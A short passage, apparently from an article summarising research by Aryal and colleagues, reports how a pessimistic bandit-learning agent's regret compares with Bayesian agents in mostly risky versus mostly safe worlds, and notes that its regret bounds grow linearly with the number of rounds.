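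In another experiment, the agent did learn, but preparing for the worst increased its regret when most worlds were safe. One of two actions gave a reward more often than the other, but in some worlds it also carried a risk of losing 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, the agent's median regret over a run was 9.6, compared with about 610 for a Bayesian agent that started out 99% sure that the world was safe. When 99% of worlds were safe, the agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent that expected this. Aryal and colleagues also report that their regret bounds grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so they haven't shown that the agent's average regret goes to zero.
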